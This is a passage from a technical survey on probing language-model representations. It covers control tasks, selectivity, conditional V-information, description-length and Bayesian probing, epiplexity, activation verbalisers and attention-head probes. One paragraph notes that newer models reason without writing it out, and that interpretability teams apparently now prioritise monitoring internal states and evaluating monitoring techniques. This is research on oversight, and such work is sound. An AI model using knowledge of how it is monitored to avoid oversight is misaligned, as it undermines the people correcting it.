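The untrained network almost matches layer 2 on tagging, but its states are much easier to memorise from, so the probes may have reached similar scores in different ways. The scores therefore don't show that training taught layer 2 next to nothing about grammar. In a similar comparison in 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that the advantage of trained networks became clear when the probe had fewer labelled sentences to learn from.

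A random-weight baseline is useful only for limited observers, because the injectivity theorem for decoder-only models covers untrained networks too. The difference attributed to training also depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors, so their baseline includes any grammatical information in those vectors.

Spiridonov and colleagues randomised one layer at a time in image networks and kept that layer's input unchanged. They compared how much of the input a linear decoder could reconstruct from the trained layer and from the random one. In 10 of 13 trained networks, the trained layers preserved less of the input on average than the random ones. The average differences ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 on a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction. These differences are small compared with the drop in reconstruction with depth that they found in most networks,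 so the drop probably depends more on each layer's shape and input than on its own trained weights.

A small difference can hide larger effects that cancel out. In ResNet50, the average difference between trained and random weights was only −0.003. Spiridonov and colleagues then copied single properties of the trained weights onto random layers, which revealed three effects that the first comparison alone would have missed. Copying the directions to which the trained weights respond (their singular vectors) raised the score by 0.035. Copying how strongly they respond along each direction lowered it by 0.021, and matching how often the units are active lowered it by 0.022.

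Decoders were also fitted to shuffled targets to check for memorisation. These decoders should score about zero on new data, but wider ones exceeded a limit of 0.1 in 42% of cases. The sign of the difference between trained and random layers was more robust, as it was the same for the linear decoder and the widest one in 18 of 20 comparisons.

### What high selectivity establishes

If a probe is accurate and highly selective, it cannot learn an arbitrary label for every word from these states, given the amount of training data it had. So its success on the real task must depend on some regularity in how the states relate to the tags, beyond the fact that the states identify words.

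The regularity need not come from the layer under study or from context. Trained word vectors tend to put nouns near other nouns, so a linear probe can separate many nouns from many verbs with a single boundary. Random labels have no such pattern, so the probe has to learn them word by word. This is one reason the network with untrained recurrent weights can have a selectivity of 20.6. High selectivity also doesn't show whether the network uses the tag.

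Low selectivity is just as easy to misread. Suppose a state has one entry for each tag, with a 1 for the correct tag and 0 for the others. A linear probe tags every word correctly but does badly on the control task, because the tag does little to identify the word. If the state also has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 for the others, the tag is exactly as easy to read as before. But the probe can now also give every word it saw in training its random label, so selectivity falls almost to zero.

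Selectivity therefore depends on how readable both the word and the tag are. Layer 2 of ELMo may score higher because it represents tags better or merely because it represents words worse, and the control task doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What BERT adds to the word alone

Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and change the representation instead. Their control function $c$ takes a state, works out which word it belongs to, and returns a fixed vector for that word. This removes the context but leaves the ambiguity of the language in place. The gain is the information that the state has and the fixed vector lacks:

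$$\mathcal{G} = I(Z;R) - I(Z;c(R)) = H(Z|c(R)) - H(Z|R)$$

The gain is never negative, by the data-processing inequality. If no two states coincide, the true gain is the information that the rest of the sentence provides about the tag once the word is known, so it is again a property of the language rather than of BERT.

Real probes only estimate it. Pimentel and colleagues compared a version of BERT trained on many languages with two kinds of fixed vector. FastText is a set of pretrained word vectors in which related words tend to have similar vectors. "One-hot" starts with a random vector for each word and adjusts it while training the probe, so the starting vectors carry no information about how words are related. Each estimate comes from the best of 50 trained probes. The table gives the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, remaining given BERT's state or the fastText vector, and BERT's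 estimated gain over each baseline.

| Language | Training words | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
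| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.51 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The part-of-speech tags had about 3 bits of entropy in each language, and knowing the word alone removed most of it. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging is a poor test of the syntactic information in a network's representations. BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages at labeling the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, a task that relies more on context. The gains ranged from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits in English, where the gain was 12% of the entropy.

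The negative gains come from the probes. Each cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by the probe's divergence, so

$$\text{estimated gain} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}$$

In Turkish the estimate is −0.13 bits. The true gain is at least zero, so the BERT probe must have been at least 0.13 bits further from the true probabilities than the fastText probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data, from which the BERT probe has to learn everything that the fastText vector makes easy to read. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Marathi has the smallest training set and a clear positive gain, while Finnish has more than 160,000 training words and a negative gain.

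The last column of the table shows that the choice of baseline also matters. Both baselines depend only on the word, so an ideal observer would learn the same from either (as long as no two words share a fastText vector). Yet in Tamil, fastText leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and one-hot leaves 1.57, because a one-hot vector doesn't help with a word that never occurred in training. BERT's gain in Tamil is therefore −0.11 bits over fastText but +0.99 bits over one-hot. Pimentel and colleagues set out to measure mutual information, but their estimates behave like differences in usable information because they depend on how easy the baseline is to read.

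### Giving the probe the baseline as well

Subtracting a baseline has a further problem for limited observers, even with unlimited data. Suppose 45% of the words in a text are "cat", always a noun, 45% are "eat", always a verb, and 10% are "walk", which is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. Suppose also that a layer encodes only the part of speech of "walk". Its state is 1 when "walk" is a noun, −1 when "walk" is a verb, and 0 for both "cat" and "eat".

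| Input to the probe | Uncertainty left (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| State only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Word and state | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The layer resolves every case that the word leaves ambiguous, but subtracting the word's score from the state's score gives −0.8 bits, which makes the layer's contribution look negative.

Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing for this situation. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the state, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in loss estimates the conditional V-information:

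$$I_V(R\to Z|B) = H_V(Z|B) - H_V(Z|B,R)$$

In the example this is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits, so the measure counts the cases the layer resolved and subtracts nothing for what it dropped.

The definition requires a stronger form of optional ignorance: V must contain decoders that ignore whichever inputs the observer lacks. Linear probes meet this condition, but a network whose frozen first layer mixes all the inputs together may not. When the condition holds, conditional V-information is never negative, like ordinary V-information.

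For an ideal observer, subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it give the same result whenever the baseline can be computed from the state, as in Pimentel and colleagues' gain. Giving the observer the word as well as the state adds nothing, because the observer can already compute the word from the state. A linear probe may be unable to recover the word from a deep layer's state, and the two methods then give different results.

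They differ in RoBERTa. Hewitt and colleagues used linear softmax probes to predict the 17 tags, with RoBERTa's context-free word vectors as the baseline. Their measurements give the following amounts of usable information about the tag beyond the baseline.

| Layer | Subtracting the baseline (bits) | Conditioning on it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
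| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Measured by subtraction, the advantage shrinks by a fifth between layers 4 and 12, but measured by conditioning, it hardly changes. So the information that a linear probe can no longer use in the deep layers is mostly information that was already in the word vector, while what the context added remains usable. The effect was weaker for grammatical relations, and for names and sentiment the trend across layers was the same with either method.

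The method also helps with the disagreement over ELMo. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditioning narrows the gap, giving 0.22 and 0.20. Hewitt and Liang were therefore right that word identity had exaggerated layer 1's advantage. But layer 1 is still slightly ahead, so its lower selectivity is not evidence that it represents tags less well.

Conditioning discounts only the information in the chosen baseline. If the baseline is the word itself, a layer that merely copied the neighbouring word into each state would still score well, because "the" before "walk" is a strong clue that "walk" is a noun. An untrained network may do something similar, so a comparison with random weights is still needed.

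### When position gives the answer away

Word identity is the obvious shortcut in tagging, but other tasks have other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the states of two language models as they wrote a chain of thought, meaning text that works through a problem before answering. They copied each state into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether it now answered correctly. On average, it did so for 17% of the states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

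Linear probes could predict the outcome from the state alone. Their average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, on questions held out from training. But states from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating a state's position in the chain, without detecting anything about the solution.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. The first gives every state at a given position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word. The second shuffles the real outcomes among states at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate but the labels no longer depend on which question a state came from. A probe can beat chance on this second control only by learning which positions have higher success rates.

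The real probes beat the random-label control by an average of 0.22 AUC for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, and the shuffled control by 0.28 and 0.26. They beat the shuffled control in all 50 combinations of model and task. In the weakest case, Qwen on questions about causes, the real probe's AUC was only 0.52, slightly below the random-label control's. Apart from such cases, position explains only a small part of the probes' success.

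The shuffled control may also answer Pimentel and colleagues' complaint about ambiguity. For tagging, one could shuffle the real tags among all the occurrences of each word. "Love" would still be tagged as a noun or a verb in the right proportions, but a probe could learn only those proportions. Its score would show how much of the real task can be done by knowing each word's usual tags.

Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe has only learned to recognise easy questions. Copied states may succeed more often on these questions, and shuffling also breaks the link between questions and outcomes. Such a probe would therefore outperform the shuffled control even if it could not tell good states from bad ones within a single chain.

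### Decoders that write text

Some newer decoders are language models that take a state from a target model and describe it in words or answer questions about it. These verbalisers can reveal things that nobody thought to label, but they already contain a great deal of knowledge. Unlike an ordinary probe, which starts without knowledge and learns from labelled states, a verbaliser may contain the answer before it receives any state.

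*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts a state into the verbaliser while it processes a prompt, then lets it continue. LIT first trains the verbaliser to answer questions about states. Earlier work had tested both methods on facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the target's input. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the input text but no states. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both methods.

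The states may have served as a copy of the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input from the states of one middle layer, then had Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama again averaged 64% across the six question categories, about the same as LIT. This fits the evidence that states preserve the prompt. A correct answer on these tests shows that the verbaliser could tell what the target had read, but not that the target had retrieved the fact.

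A proper control needs facts that the target has learned and the verbaliser hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people with home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes matched what a person's name suggests, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained another target on the shuffled biographies, LIT's score fell to 3%. The verbalisers gave the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests that they inferred the attributes from the names. When the people and their attributes were fantastical, both methods scored zero on everything.

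The verbalisers may have scored zero because they could not produce an unfamiliar word, even if the states contained the information. So Li and colleagues taught the verbaliser the invented facts too. LIT then averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. With a target that had never learned the facts, they averaged 27% and 37%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Still, the verbalisers did about equally well whether or not the target had learned the facts, which suggests that they were not reading the answers from its states.

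These experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and verbalisers that were not trained to describe states faithfully. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a check into the training. One language model describes a state in words, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The researchers train both models to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. In the models they evaluated, the rebuilt states captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

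The second model receives only the text, so the text must carry information about the state, but that information need not go beyond what is in the input. The second model starts as a copy of the target's early layers, so if the description just repeated the prompt, the model could in principle recompute much of the state from it. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't rule out the explanation that Li and colleagues found for the earlier methods.

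Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have other evidence that the descriptions reflect the target's processing. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet it would normally end with "rabbit", the description of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into states, and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, and this led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

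The descriptions also contain false claims. If the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually get the theme right and the details wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

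Demand for such tools is growing anyway, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into monitoring internal states directly. Lindsey says it makes evaluating monitoring techniques more urgent, as well as improving and deploying them.

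## Counting the data and complexity that extraction takes

V-information assumes that the observer already has the best decoder in V. The usable information is the same whether finding that decoder takes ten labelled examples or ten million. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this matters. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and its label is the parity of the bits at certain secret positions (whether the number of 1s there is odd or even). One representation is the raw string, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong, say, one time in ten.

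If V contains a decoder for every possible set of positions, the raw string has 1 bit of usable information about the label, while the noisy copy has only 0.53. But if $d$ is 1,000 and the observer has seen 500 labelled strings, it can work out the label of a new string only by combining strings it has seen, and the chance that some combination produces the new string is at most 1 in $2^{500}$. The observer needs about 1,000 examples before it can do better than guess from the raw string, but only a few to learn that the noisy copy usually matches the label.

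Finzi and colleagues similarly object that a limit on V can restrict how long a decoder takes to run but leaves out the time needed to find the decoder.

### Sending labels to someone who has only the states

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the cost of finding a decoder by treating the labels as a message. Alice has a list of states with their labels. Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they have already agreed on a decoder $p$, the message takes

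$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(z_i|r_i)$$

bits, give or take one, which is the decoder's total cross-entropy loss. But Bob doesn't have the decoder that Alice trained, so the message must also convey the decoder, directly or indirectly. The description length of the labels is the length of the whole message.

The online code does this indirectly. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels using a code that treats all $K$ possible labels as equally likely. Both of them train the probe on these labels, and Alice uses the result to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. Bob's probe is always identical to Alice's, so she never has to send any weights. If $p_j$ is the probe trained on the first $t_j$ labels, and the last block ends at $t_S$, the message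 takes

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} \log_2 p_j(z_i|r_i)$$

bits. The probe has to predict each label before training on it, so a probe that learns quickly gives a short code.

Consider a text with four nouns and four verbs, and let the probe be a table that Alice and Bob update after every word. The table gives a tag the probability $(a+1)/(b+2)$, where $b$ is the number of times the state has occurred so far and $a$ is the number of times it had that tag. Suppose one layer puts all nouns in state A and all verbs in state B. The table then gives the four nouns' correct tags probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, in order. Their product is 1/5, so encoding the noun tags takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. The verb tags take the same number of bits, for a total of 4.64.

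Another layer spreads the words over eight states, four for nouns and four for verbs, and each state occurs once in the text. The table has never seen any of these states before, so each tag costs 1 bit. In general, $n$ words in one state cost $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which gives these totals for longer texts with the same proportions:

| Words in the text | Two states (bits) | Eight states (bits) |
|---|---|---|
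| 8 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 80 | 10.7 | 27.7 |
| 800 | 17.3 | 53.3 |

For an observer who may use any table, both layers have 1 bit of usable information per word. The code lengths differ because the second table has four times as many entries to learn.

### Sending the decoder itself

Alice could instead send the probe's weights, followed by the labels encoded with that probe. She would have to round the weights first, and a fine grid would waste bits on digits that hardly affect the predictions. The variational code avoids choosing a grid. Alice and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights. Alice then fits a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that need to be precise and wide for the others. The length is

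$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[-\sum_i\log_2 p_\theta(z_i|r_i)\Big]$$

The second term is the average cost of the labels when the weights $\theta$ come from $\beta$. The first is the cost of the weights, and its justification is known as the bits-back argument. Alice picks the weights at random from $\beta$ and sends them using a code based on $\alpha$. Once Bob has the labels, he can work out $\beta$ himself and recover the random bits that Alice used to make her pick. Those bits could have carried another message, so she subtracts them from the cost. With a grid of spacing $\epsilon$ and $m$ weights, the net cost is

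$$-\log_2\big(\alpha(\theta)\epsilon^m\big)+\log_2\big(\beta(\theta)\epsilon^m\big)=\log_2\frac{\beta(\theta)}{\alpha(\theta)}$$

The spacing cancels, and the average over $\beta$ is the divergence in the formula.

Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Specifying that the weight is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes 3.3 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can keep its prior distribution, which takes 0 bits.

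### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control, in which every word has one random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors, before any context. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then the control.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
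|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags are less than 6 points apart, but the variational code for the random tags is more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but their code is still longer. The training method for the variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

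Some of this gap is built into the control task, because nothing in the states can predict the random tag of a word that Bob has not seen before. If the text has 10,000 different words and each random tag has 4 bits of entropy, any code for those tags needs at least 40,000 bits on average. The short code for the real tags is therefore more informative than the long code for the control.

That finding held up well when Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 1, the variational code for the real tags stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits, while the code for the control ranged from 468 to 648. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control than on the real task in eight of the ten settings, but the control always had the longer code. Changing the random seed could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy on real tags,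 but not which had the shorter code.

The two codes do not always rank networks the same way. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. For part-of-speech tags, the variational code was 483 kilobits long using the word vectors alone, 273 using layer 1 of the untrained network and 209 using layer 1 of the trained one. So most of the saving came from context that even random weights can mix in. For coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 kilobits against 65).

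Voita and Titov also estimate how much of the online code describes the decoder, by subtracting the final probe's loss on all the labels from the code's total length. In the eight-word example with two states, the final table gives every correct tag a probability of 5/6, so the labels would take 2.10 bits, leaving 2.54 for the decoder. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call this subtraction a non-rigorous heuristic because it does not provide a message of that length from which Bob could rebuild the decoder.

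In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify it. They prove that the difference is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights, measured with a code suited to the weights that training tends to produce. The proof assumes that the trained model gives the correct labels at least as much probability as someone could assign them from its weights and the inputs. This can fail if the model fits its training data badly, or memorises so thoroughly that the weights nearly identify the labels. Three of the 99 networks they trained on one set of images fit so poorly that the difference was negative. A probe that memorises a control task may well break the assumption too, so its estimated size should be treated with some caution. The total code length does not depend on this argument.

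### How the amount of data changes the ranking

In the parity example, an ideal learner that starts with the raw string needs 1 bit to encode each label it can't yet work out. After 1,000 such labels, it has identified the secret positions and needs no more bits. With the noisy copy, it needs 0.47 bits for every label. The noisy copy therefore gives a shorter total code up to about 2,130 labels, and the raw string gives a shorter one beyond that.

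Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in ELMo. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest online code for the part-of-speech tags, 12% shorter than layer 1's, but with 474,838 words, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. Both results are valid, but the first is little help in choosing a layer when labelled data is plentiful.

They propose fixing the quality of the decoder instead of the amount of data. Let $L(i)$ be the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples, and $\varepsilon$ a loss that counts as good enough. The surplus description length is

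$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\ L(i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The surplus adds up the excess loss during learning and stops growing once the probe is good enough, assuming that more data never makes the probe worse. With a tolerance of 0.1, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. The probe on layer 0 never reached the tolerance, so its surplus is known only to exceed 40,882. With 461 words, the method gives only lower bounds for all three layers, so the researcher can see that it is too early to judge.

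### An agent that is still learning

The online code adds up a learner's losses over all of its training. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, ask how much the state helps the learner at one point in that training. Both had worked on the earlier argument that, for an ideal observer, BERT's embeddings carry exactly as much information as the sentence.

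Their observer is a Bayesian agent. It starts with a family of decoders with parameters $\theta$ and a prior over those parameters. After seeing a set $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples, it gives more weight to the parameters that predicted them well, and averages:

$$p(z|r,d_N)=\int p(z|r,\theta)\,p(\theta|d_N)\,d\theta$$

It also has a belief $p(z|d_N)$ for when it doesn't see the state. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the two expected losses:

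$$I(R\to Z\,|\,d_N)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(Z|d_N)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(Z|R,d_N)\big]$$

The averages use the true distribution of states and labels, so being confidently wrong does not raise the agent's score. If we treat the learner with the updating table as such an agent, after eight words it gets 0.74 bits per word from the two-state layer and 0.42 from the eight-state layer. Both figures approach 1 bit as the text gets longer.

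Unlike V-information, this quantity can be negative. Suppose the state and the label are two independent fair coins, but the agent's prior leads it to expect a match with probability 2/3. Without the state, its loss is 1 bit. With the state, it is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32+\tfrac12\log_2 3\approx 1.085 \text{ bits}$$

so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. The agent's family may contain a decoder that ignores the state, but the agent has not yet learned to prefer it.

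As the data grow, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the agent's family contains the true distribution and some technical conditions hold. If the family does not contain the true distribution, the limit is V-information, where V is the set of decoders to which the prior gives some weight. Description length usually has no such limit, because every label that the state leaves uncertain adds to it.

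Pimentel and Cotterell measured learning curves in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, from one labelled example to each language's full dataset. They trained probes with zero to two hidden layers, using the single most probable setting of the weights instead of averaging over all settings. For part-of-speech tags, random vectors (one per word) gave far less information than fastText at first, but slowly caught up as the data grew, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this, since both representations identify the word. In English, the BERT-like model ALBERT made the most information available. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT provided about as much as fastText.

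On the harder task of labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT and related models had negative values when data were scarce, meaning that the agent would have done better to ignore the models' states and guess from how common each relation was. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, since the states have many entries and the prior constrains the probe only weakly. FastText's values were positive even with little data.

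### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, applies the idea of description length to an entire dataset $D$, with no labels needed. The observer may use any program that can generate data and calculate probabilities within a time limit $T$. Among these, take the program $P^\star$ that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(D)]\big\}$$

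where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity is $|P^\star|$, which measures the structure that this observer can extract. The time-bounded entropy is the other term, $\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P^\star(D)]$, which measures what remains unpredictable.

A long string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string equal probability. A string that repeats 01 forever is low in both. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long output. For an ideal observer, the output has only as much entropy as the seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial-time observer it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

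Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate both quantities by training neural networks. The quick estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, the same subtraction that Voita and Titov used for probes. The rigorous estimate, requential coding, compresses a student network as it learns from a teacher network. The student generates possible training examples from a shared random seed, and the message records which ones to train on. Each step lengthens the message by roughly the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Bob never needs the teacher. For each computing budget, the researchers look for the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total description.

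Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare web text, chess games and small images, with a budget of $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations and models of up to 160 million parameters. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Text had the most epiplexity, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers so well to other tasks.

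Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, whatever that structure is about, so it does not show whether a state encodes part of speech. It also has a conditional version, for predicting one variable from another, which could be applied to tags and states. The conditional value would be low if the tag is easy to read, for example when the state has one entry for each tag and a tiny program can read it off. A scrambled encoding needs a longer program, so its conditional epiplexity is higher. The value is also low if the observer can't decode the tag at all, and only the remaining entropy distinguishes this case from the easy one.

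### What Alice and Bob must agree on

Voita and Titov conclude that description length removes the need to search for the right probe settings. Their ten settings support this, but all are small networks of the same general kind. As Yang and colleagues explain, a family of decoders does not determine a code. A code corresponds to a single probability distribution over the possible messages, so researchers have to choose how to get one distribution from the family. For the online code, they choose the architecture, starting weights, training procedure and blocks, and for the variational code, they choose a prior.

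These choices can produce any ranking. In the example with eight states, suppose Alice and Bob agree in advance to treat the four noun states as one and the four verb states as another. The eight-word message then shrinks from 8 bits to 4.64, the same as for the layer with two states. If they agree on the correct table for the eight states, the message takes no bits, and the layer that was harder to decode becomes the easier one. A Bayesian agent's prior can also produce any ranking when data are scarce. With unlimited data, the prior affects the ranking only through the decoders it rules out, so the ranking still depends on the choice of V.

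Choosing a time budget also means choosing an observer, and a larger budget does not always reveal more structure. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of cells many steps ahead, where each cell changes according to a simple rule. With limited computing power, the best models predicted the final row directly, and epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because the models were learning more elaborate patterns. Above a certain budget, models that worked through the steps one by one did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly because the rule they had to learn is short. The estimates also depend on the training method. Qiu and colleagues shortened their codes by averaging the teacher's weights over time, without making the student worse.

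V either contains a decoder or excludes it, whereas a code or a prior can penalize a complicated decoder without excluding it, and enough data can outweigh the penalty. But the result still depends on the learner. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge this for all the measures they compare, including their own, and recommend that benchmarks specify the labelled data, the tolerance and the probing algorithm in advance.

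## The network's own later layers as the observer

A probe learns from labelled states, and what it finds depends on its data, prior and training method. The network's own training has already fixed the weights of its later layers, so they compute a single function of the state. That function may ignore information that every probe finds.

Suppose the subject of a sentence is "man", "men", "woman" or "women", and a layer describes it with three numbers. The first, $r_1$, is 1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural. The second, $r_2$, is 1 in formal texts and −1 in informal ones. The third, $r_3$, is 2 for women and −2 for men. The rest of the network only chooses between "is" and "are". It gives "is" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where

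$$s = 3r_1 + 0.1r_2$$

A linear probe can read all three properties perfectly. The network's last step has the same form as a linear probe, so it could also read gender after retraining. With its present weights, it does not use $r_3$. It does read formality, but formality changes the probability of "is" by less than one percentage point and never changes which verb is likelier. The later computation may therefore extract less as trained than it could after retraining, and some of what it extracts may not change its answer.

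### A probe shaped like an attention head

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measure how much information a component of a network could extract from the state it reads. They propose that a probe should have exactly the same form as that component. The family V then contains every function the component could compute with different weights, and V-information is an upper limit on what it extracts with its actual weights. The last step of a language model computes linear scores for words, so under this principle its probe should be linear.

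They applied it to attention heads and syntax trees. A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on, and attention heads are the only components of a transformer that read several words at once. For words $i$ and $j$ with states $r_i$ and $r_j$, a head computes the score

$$\alpha_{ij} = (Kr_i)^\top Qr_j$$

with two trained matrices, $K$ and $Q$. A softmax turns the scores into weights $w_{ij}$, which determine how much one word's vector draws on another's.

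The probe has matrices of the same size but learns them from scratch, using sentences with known trees. To find a tree's probability, it multiplies the weights on the tree's links and divides the result by the sum of these products over all possible trees. If the weights for one tree multiply to 0.4 and the products for all trees sum to 0.5, that tree gets a probability of 0.8.

A deep network estimated the total information about the tree at 31.2 bits per English sentence. The table gives the best layer of each model.

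| Model | Layer | Extractable by a head (bits) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The probe could not do this with the states of an untrained network. When Pimentel and colleagues forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, a restriction inspired by earlier syntax probes, the best result fell to 23 bits. So with a probe of slightly the wrong form, they would have underestimated what a head could do.

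They then replaced the probe's weights in the formula with BERT's own attention weights. None of the trained heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. BERT may still use syntax, because several heads could each handle part of the tree, or a head could respond to syntax without its weights matching the tree's links. But the 28.0 bits were measured with a head retrained to recover syntax trees, a task that no head in BERT had to learn.

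The same gap can appear when a model gives a wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one. This was about 37 times the rate expected by chance. The probe has the same form as the model's last step, so a retrained last step could have corrected most of these errors. (The comparison is a little unfair to the model, whose last step has to choose words in every context, while the probe had only one task to learn.)

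### States that lead to the same output

Let $F$ be the fixed computation that turns a state into the network's output. Two states are equivalent for the later layers if

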